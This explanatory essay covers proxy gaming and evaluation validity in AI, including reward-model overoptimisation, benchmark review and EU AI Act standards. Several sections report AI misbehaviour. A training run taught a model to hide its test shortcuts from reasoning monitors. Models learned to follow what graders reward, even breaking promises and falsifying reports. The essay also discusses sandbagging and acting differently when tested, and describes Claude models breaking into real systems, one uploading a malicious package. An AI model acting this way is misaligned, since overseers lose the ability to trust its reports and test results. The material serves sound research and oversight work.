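Leaving something out of the proxy is especially risky when resources are limited. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, and the community's well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

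Suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two attributes at 7, for a true value of 16. As the system raises its proxy from 2 to 10, it could reach a state where all four attributes equal 5 and the true value is 20. But the proxy can still rise to its maximum of 14.1, where revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The true value is then also 14.1, lower than at the start.

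Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, the omitted attributes end up at their lowest possible values. The result can be arbitrarily bad if those values are low enough and gains in some attributes cannot indefinitely make up for losses in others.

A proxy can also include too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for something that is only a means to the goal can lead to severe misalignment. Suppose a research assistant earns 100 points for each finished report, which takes 50 hours, including 10 hours of gathering sources. If the proxy adds 5 points for each hour of gathering, finishing reports earns an average of 3 points an hour, while gathering sources forever earns 5.

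These results don't explain why designers thought the proxy was good. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) addresses this by requiring a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. It defines reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

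One test used a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The aim was short commutes and the proxy was average speed, which correlated with short commutes when the cars drove as people do. Training on average speed led the self-driving cars to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars stuck behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely. The score for commuting time was about 25 times worse than under the base policy. People hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so data on human driving could not have revealed the problem.

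### The rise and fall of the gold score

By 2022 developers had often seen training on a reward model help at first and then do harm, but nobody had measured the effect carefully because it would have taken too many human judgments. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a chatbot against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

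They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score (best-of-n). To measure how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point, they used the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the probabilities of its answers are unchanged and grows as they shift. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

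best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-n curve would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. The gold score would reach 1.25 at that point and fall back to zero at d = 5. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

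Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from the training but overoptimised about as much. The researchers attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart.

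The experiment used GPT-3 models and one kind of task, so its coefficients are mostly of historical interest, but a similar rise and fall has appeared elsewhere. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites work by Rafailov and colleagues that found it when developers trained a chatbot without a separate reward model.

A gold reward model is still a proxy for people. Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar arrangement and decided against training a chatbot directly on the gold model, because they found that enough optimisation could hack that model too. People's satisfaction may therefore start to fall before the gold score peaks.

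### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The reasoning serves as a proxy for what the model is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

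Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, shortcut-related language in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but shortcut-related features in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

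In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts, although the extra shortcuts may have had another cause. It is a case of causal Goodhart, because the penalty acted on the description of the behaviour without removing the behaviour. Google does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this case as an example of why.

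### Learning what the grader wants

A model that does what its designers intended and a model that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed too.

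The experiment used two copies of a model, each trained on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's texts, the grader rewards code written with list comprehensions, while the developer prefers for-loops. In the second copy's texts, these preferences are reversed. The *grader gap* is the rate at which the first copy writes list comprehensions minus the rate for the second. If the rates were 90% and 20%, the gap would be 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative if the model followed the developer's preference, and near zero if neither preference affected its code.

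The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to be larger in later versions. The gaps stayed small and comparatively flat when the documents set other parties against each other, such as the user and the developer, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to every authority mentioned in the documents.

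The effect extended to honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then could not finish the task without it. Whether the model kept its promise depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, far more so in the late version than in the early one. The result was similar in a second test, where the model faced pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

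The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards had an average gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap grew far less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to hack less thoroughly. The researchers also trained three models, one each to flatter the user, the grader and the developer. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model favoured.

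The o3 results come from a single run, and training on invented documents may change more than one belief. Still, the results fit the idea that long training on graded tasks makes models more sensitive to grading. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework to explain why a trait becomes more common during such training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

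### Limiting drift

If a proxy is reliable only near ordinary behaviour, developers can penalise the system for moving away from it. In RLHF they usually subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence from the original chatbot. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee for a different measure of drift, the *chi-squared divergence* (χ²). If the proxy and the target have correlation r under the base policy, then

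gain in target ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

where the gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. Take a correlation of 0.8. If the proxy gains 0.9 with a χ² of 1, the target must gain at least 0.375. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.1 but χ² to 4, the lower bound is −0.125, so the target may have got worse.

The choice of divergence measure matters when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose training makes the glitch from the earlier example appear in one answer in ten instead of one in 1,000. The KL divergence is about 0.37, compared with 0.43 for choosing the best of three answers, but the χ² divergence is about 9.8, compared with 0.8. KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, while χ² grows with the ratio itself, so χ² penalises a large increase in the probability of a rare output much more heavily. *The Strong, Weak and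 Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites a paper whose title states that a KL penalty does not mitigate heavy-tailed errors in the reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared six kinds of drift limit. The table gives the true reward for the best of them in each simulation. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy, no limit | Proxy, best limit | Trained on the true reward |
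|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tried |

Limiting drift from the base policy prevented reward hacking in every case, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. A good policy there may have to differ greatly from the base policy, and a drift limit rules out unfamiliar behaviour whether it is good or bad.

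The limit's effect also depends on whether it applies to single actions or to the situations they lead to. In the blood-sugar simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step looked similar to it, but over time left patients with dangerous glucose levels. Training with the usual KL penalty on actions did not improve on the base policy there. The best limits accounted for how often the policy reached each situation.

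Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths for each limit and could use the true reward to choose the best one to report, an advantage that a real project would lack. A developer who cannot observe the true reward would have to estimate it from an audited sample, and would also need such a sample to estimate r.

### Stopping early, combining proxies and renewing them

Stopping training near the gold score's peak avoids the later decline but does not raise the peak. The proxy score also does not show where the peak is. In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, and it did not improve the gold score for a given amount of drift. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

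An *ensemble* averages the scores of several reward models or takes the lowest, which is meant to help when the models make different mistakes. In the earlier example with an error variance of 0.25, averaging five models with independent errors would reduce the variance to 0.05, and a score of 3 would imply an expected target of 2.86 instead of 2.4. If the errors of each pair of models had a correlation of 0.8, the variance would fall only to 0.21 and the expected target would be 2.48. Reward models trained on the same comparisons could easily have errors this strongly correlated.

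Developers can also update the proxy during training by collecting new human comparisons of the chatbot's latest answers, which adds these unfamiliar answers to the reward model's training data. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total drift into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score. The regressional error remains. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct an existing proxy and proves under its assumptions that the best policy for the corrected proxy does at least as well as the reference policy.

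New feedback does not help if people judge by appearances. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have rewarded the same trick.

### Keeping a measure out of training

The most direct way to detect overoptimisation is to track the target with a measure that training never uses. A team could have specialists rate 200 answers from each saved version of a chatbot, and stop training when the ratings fall while the reward model's scores keep rising. The sample has to be large enough to show the fall, and a sample of 200 will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

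A team that keeps the ratings out of the reward can still optimise for them by hand. If it picks the highest-rated of 20 versions, luck inflates the winner's rating, as it does in a search through many candidate proxies, so the team needs a new sample of ratings to estimate how good that version is. If it then adjusts the training until the new ratings improve as well, it is optimising for those ratings too.

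Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that responds to grading may score highly on alignment tests because it infers what the tests reward. A good score would then no longer distinguish it from a model that behaves well for the right reasons. This can happen even if the developers have never trained on those tests, as long as the model can recognise them as tests. Observing ordinary use gives the model fewer clues, but developers can make those observations only after people have begun to rely on the model.

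## Using tests as evidence of capability and behaviour

Before a model's release, developers and regulators rely mainly on tests. An *evaluation* is any test of what a model can do or tends to do. A *benchmark* is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that lets people compare models. A test score is a proxy for what the model can or will do in use.

Suppose a coding agent solves 400 of the 500 tasks in a benchmark, and a company concludes that the agent can fix 80% of its bugs. That conclusion depends on four inferences:

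- *From items to construct.* The 500 tasks must be a fair sample of bug-fixing. If they come from well-known public projects, the agent may have seen the answers in training.
- *From scoring rule to quality.* Code that passes the automatic tests must be code that the company would accept.
- *From test setting to use.* The agent must do as well on the company's own code, with vague requests and colleagues' half-finished changes, as it did in the test.
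- *From elicited ability to full ability.* The testers' prompts, tools and number of attempts must have brought out what the agent can do.

Elicitation matters most when testers want to show that a model *cannot* do something. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, a single attempt will probably fail, but ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. Weak elicitation does a customer little harm if it makes a useful product look worse than it is, but it may cause a safety evaluator to miss a danger.

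### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well published benchmarks support the claims their makers base on them. They began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out irrelevant papers, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each one, an expert recorded the ability its makers wanted to measure, the tasks, the scoring rule and the claims.

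About 78% of the papers defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took tasks only from easily obtained datasets. Convenient tasks can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, mathematics exams that ban calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score does not show that a model can handle larger numbers.

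About 81% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Without those estimates, readers can easily make too much of small differences in scores. If two models score 82% and 78% on separate samples of 200 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about eight percentage points, so the scores do not show which model is better.

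Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Recommendation | Applied to GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | The definition is clear, but the problems need both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so assess the effect of each |
| Measure only that ability | Let the model answer with an expression and have the scorer do the arithmetic |
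| Choose representative tasks | The writers worked from varied prompts; add reworded versions of the questions |
| State the limits of reused data | The makers wrote the questions from scratch |
| Prepare for leaks into training data | Keep some questions secret, and add a unique string that makes copies easier to find |
| Compare models statistically | The makers used a large sample and repeated their runs |
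| Analyse the errors | The makers did not, but later researchers did and used the results to improve models |
| Justify the claim of validity | Explain how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general |

They consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics, although leaked questions have probably inflated scores over time. They want more clarity when people use it to measure logical reasoning.

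Benchmarks also need convergent validity, which means that scores on different tests of the same ability should correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematical reasoning, which several benchmarks are meant to measure.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52), so the percentages are approximate.

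### Grading agents

In an agent benchmark, an agent may take hundreds of steps, sometimes while another model plays a customer. A program or a separate model then grades the result. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) collects evidence of errors at each stage. One study of ten popular agent benchmarks found flawed tasks in seven and flawed scoring in seven. In one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. Another study found that changing the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

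Graders can also disagree, and raw agreement figures can hide this. Two graders who each pass 90% of runs at random will agree 82% of the time. Statistics such as kappa correct for chance, but 26 of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed reported no such statistic. This is not an estimate for the whole field, because Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure, and five of them involved no rating at all. In one study that did report kappa, simple text matching scored 0.05 against human graders, which is close to chance. The best AI judge scored 0.57, while two people scored 0.84 with each other.

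Caban also proposes, as a heuristic, multiplying the validity of the three stages. If the tasks keep 70% of the valid signal, the simulation 80% and the grading 75%, at most 42% remains. The three numbers measure different things, so the product is more useful as a reminder that errors accumulate than as a percentage.

Benchmarks can also leave out what a regulator most needs to know. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities listed in guidance for the EU's AI Act. Hallucination (the tendency to make things up) accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage, and reliability for 31.2%. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, which are central to fears of losing control of AI. This finding applies only to public benchmark questions and doesn't assess the quality of other research on these capabilities.

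### How good is the evidence on loss of control?

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) scored 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape its developers' control. Some studies covered several properties, making 25 combinations of study and property. Three of the researchers used the rubric summarised here to score each combination on three kinds of validity, and the majority score counted.

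| Validity | Reasonable | Caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct: does the test measure the property? | Precise definition; the researchers address other explanations, such as memorisation | Definition unclear at the edges; some other explanations untested | Vague definition, or obvious other explanations ignored |
| Content: does it cover the whole property? | Several aspects covered, with gaps justified | A core aspect covered, others missing | Only a narrow slice, or outside factors probably drive the result |
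| External: would the result hold in real use? | Several kinds of model, realistic conditions, varied prompts | Few models or somewhat artificial conditions | One model or scenario, unrealistic conditions, or a result that the test itself probably produced |

One "insufficient" score makes a study's evidence "speculative". If there is none, two or more "reasonable" scores make the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on which way the results point. Any other combination makes it "weakly" plausible or implausible. To judge a property overall, Uuk and colleagues take the direction that most of the evidence supports. They withhold a "highly" rating if any non-speculative study points the other way, and they call the property speculative if the evidence on each side is about equal.

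The last column of the next table shows how the judgment would change with stricter or more generous scoring.

| Property | Studies for / against | Judgment | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting and planning independently) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits training but is wrong elsewhere) | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
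| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (using knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

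These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. External validity was the most consistent weakness, with 24 of the 25 combinations scoring "caution" and one "insufficient". Many of the studies used artificial crises or told the model to pursue a goal at all costs. Better studies may not fix this, because the most realistic test of whether a model can copy itself across the internet would be to let it try, which could be dangerous.

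The scoring has weaknesses too. All three raters agreed on only 60% of scores, and their kappa was 0.24. Kappa can be misleadingly low when most ratings fall into one category, and a statistic designed for such cases gave 0.67. But 79% of the individual ratings were "caution", so the rubric did little to separate better studies from worse ones. The studies also tested only models available up to mid-2025. The negative verdict on situational awareness is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

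### Measuring ability in hours

One of the 19 studies introduced the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The study scored "caution" on all three kinds of validity as evidence of agency.

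METR first collects self-contained software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts at each task. If three people finish in two, four and eight hours, the task counts as a four-hour task. METR estimates the completion time for tasks without reliable human results.

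Next, an AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write this curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time, k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time at which the chance is 50%. That value, h, is the 50% time horizon. If h is four hours and k is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore only one hour.

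The four hours in a four-hour horizon are the time that people need for the tasks. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon may still be unable to do half of an employee's four-hour tasks, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need no background knowledge. The human times are therefore closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project.

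Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models had since reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because its previous set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

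The choice of tasks strongly affects the result. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). In a research note, METR (2026) identifies task selection as the most important source of uncertainty.

The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress,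 which matters to a regulator who wants to act at a particular horizon.

Multiplying the time a task takes people by a fixed factor does not always increase its difficulty for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

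### Passing tests and doing usable work

Automatic scoring makes the time horizon practical to measure, but it assumes that work that passes the tests is good. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a direct check of this assumption, in which an agent attempted a small set of real software tasks from open-source projects. Its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed manual review. Automatic tests can check whether code gives the right output, but a maintainer also needs code that other people can understand and change.

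Those results are from 2025, and models have since improved greatly, but the gap had not disappeared by late 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its own index of AI capabilities.

METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues reported that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these results reflect a lag rather than a fixed limit.

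Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the lag by comparing projected METR horizons with figures for real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios depend on how Naam extended METR's data and how each company defined a task, but differences this large are hard to attribute to noise.

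Another approach is to measure how much a model helps people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot is closer to ordinary use than a test of an agent working alone, but it covers only one task, with an easily measured result.

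Auditing a random sample works for code as it did for the patient charts. If maintainers accept 10 of 50 randomly chosen changes that passed the automatic tests, about 20% of the passing changes are usable, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 33%.

### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. The clues might include a familiar benchmark question, an unnaturally neat file system or a temptation that seems too convenient. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

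Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 10% of the tasks it treats as real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will break the rule in 1% of tests. A later version that recognises 99% will break the rule in 0.1% and look ten times safer, even if it behaves just as badly in use.

In tests of dangerous capabilities, a model could deliberately do badly so that its developers release it or leave it unrestricted. Researchers call this *sandbagging*. Giving the model more attempts and better tools will not reveal an ability it is hiding.

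It is hard to measure whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. When Uuk and colleagues scored the study *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, all three raters gave it "insufficient" for construct validity, because a model may recognise a public benchmark question from its training data without understanding its situation. That distinction matters for the study of situational awareness, but either kind of recognition is a problem for someone interpreting a safety score if it changes the model's behaviour.

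Testers can build tests from records of real use, or compare how a model behaves when its written reasoning mentions a test and when it does not. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and revealed many cases of cheating. This method depends on the model writing down its suspicions that it is being tested. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning showed that training can make a model mention a behaviour less often without making the behaviour rarer.

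### When the simulation was real

A model can also believe that it is in a test when its actions affect the real world. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that the environment was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

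The tests depended on the domain assumption that nothing the model did could reach the outside world. Testers can check such an assumption before each run by having a script inside the test environment try to reach an outside address, and the run should go ahead only if the attempt fails. A separate system can log outgoing traffic and stop the run if any gets through.

The incidents gave unusually realistic evidence of capability, because they showed that the models could break into systems nobody had built for a test. They are less clear evidence of behaviour, because the models had been told something false. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic nevertheless judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment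 in the four cases. A model that treats strange surroundings as a sign of a test could make the same mistake in ordinary use.

Developers can turn an incident into a new test. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test informed by an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its released version, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The strength of the 0% result as evidence of safe behaviour depends partly on the number of runs. No failures in 100 independent runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and no failures in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%. These limits apply only to situations like those in the test.

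### What a test report should state

Reporting standards for evaluations have begun to appear, and METR (2025) describes contributing to two. STREAM covers what companies should report to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and initially focused on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of evaluations by outside organisations.

For the coding agent, a useful report might contain these entries (all the details are invented):

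| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can fix routine bugs in the company's billing software, with a person approving each fix |
| Tasks | 150 bugs chosen at random from last year's 2,400, all more recent than the model's training data |
| Result and uncertainty | 96 solved on the first attempt, or 64% (95% interval 56% to 71%) |
| Elicitation | Three prompt designs, tuned on 20 other bugs; 117 solved within four attempts |
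| Check on the scoring | Two maintainers independently reviewed 50 of the 96 passing fixes, chosen at random; kappa 0.74; both accepted 31 |
| Differences from use | Clean copy of the code, clear instructions, no colleagues changing the same files |
| Signs of recognition | The agent's reasoning mentioned a test in nine runs; the report gives results with and without them |
| Test environment | No route to outside systems; checked before every run |

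These entries let a reader check the claim instead of relying on the headline figure. The agent's first attempt passed the tests for 64% of the bugs, but the maintainers accepted only 62% of the passing fixes they reviewed, so the first attempt was acceptable for about 40% of the bugs. The reader can also see from the report that the figure might be lower on a working copy of the code, where colleagues are changing the same files.

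## Turning a legal duty into a metric

A company that reads such a report can decide whether to pay for an agent whose first attempt is acceptable 40% of the time. A legislature has to decide what is acceptable for thousands of systems at once, and it usually does so in broad terms such as "appropriate accuracy" or "no discrimination". Somebody has to turn such a duty into something measurable before an auditor can check whether a system meets it.

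The EU's AI Act leaves most of the work of turning its legal duties into metrics to others. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to *high-risk* ones, which include many used in education, policing and public services, and AI in regulated products such as medical scanners. Article 15, in the European Commission's text, requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but gives no number for that level. Providers, the companies that develop the systems and put them on the market, must declare the accuracy and the metric in the instructions for use.

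### From the Act to a technical standard

EU product law has worked this way for decades. The legislation sets *essential requirements*, which name the results a product must achieve or the risks it must address. Standards bodies then write *harmonised standards* with the technical detail, at the European Commission's request. Following a standard is voluntary, but it brings a *presumption of conformity* once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that authorities must then prove that the product does not comply. Under *Article 40* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements".

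In Jackson's terms, the legal duty is a requirement and the standard is a specification. The method suits lifts because people broadly agree on what makes a lift safe and how to measure it. The European lift standard can therefore require the car to stop within 10 millimetres of the floor. No such agreement exists about how many errors an exam-grading system may make.

In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to develop the AI standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, brings together experts from industry, academia and civil society. It missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that an AI standard could skip its final vote if an earlier consultation went well. Comments from that consultation would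 then be left for the standard's next version. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure exceptional and temporary.

The Official Journal published the reference for the first harmonised standard, EN 18286, in October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work. The other standards were still in development late that month. In November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards bodies write the standards.

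Legislators have postponed the high-risk duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed tying the start to the readiness of supporting measures such as standards, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final text has fixed dates. The duties will begin even if the standards are late again. *Article 41*, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission write "common specifications" as a fallback.

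### What "appropriate accuracy" leaves open

Even a finished standard may not set a minimum score. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) expect the accuracy standard to focus on procedure, such as how to select and validate a metric. They identify four choices that would remain: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score is good enough.

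They illustrate the choices with an app that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". If 200 of every 100,000 people who use the app have melanoma, an app that always answers "no melanoma" is also 99.8% accurate. Suppose two real apps produce these results (the figures are invented):

| | Melanomas caught, of 200 | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| App X | 190 | 5,000 | 94.99% |
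| App Y | 120 | 100 | 99.82% |

App Y is more accurate, but it misses 80 melanomas and App X misses only 10. Choosing X prevents 70 misses but adds 4,900 false alarms, so X is better if one missed melanoma is worse than 70 false alarms. Dermatologists can describe what each error does to a patient, but how much worse one is than the other is a value judgment. Ranking the apps by accuracy implicitly treats the two errors as equally bad. The result also depends on the test data, because either app may perform better on clinic photographs than on phone pictures taken in a bathroom or on skin colours that the clinic rarely sees.

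The Commission's request to the standards bodies clarifies that "accuracy" in the Act means the ability to do the intended task, not the statistic of that name. Providers must list and justify their metrics and report accuracy for relevant groups of people. In most cases they may then assess their own compliance. So the provider makes the four choices first, and an enforcement agency may challenge them later. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from Fraunhofer FOKUS, likewise lists the suitability of accuracy thresholds among the points that need to be assessed in context.

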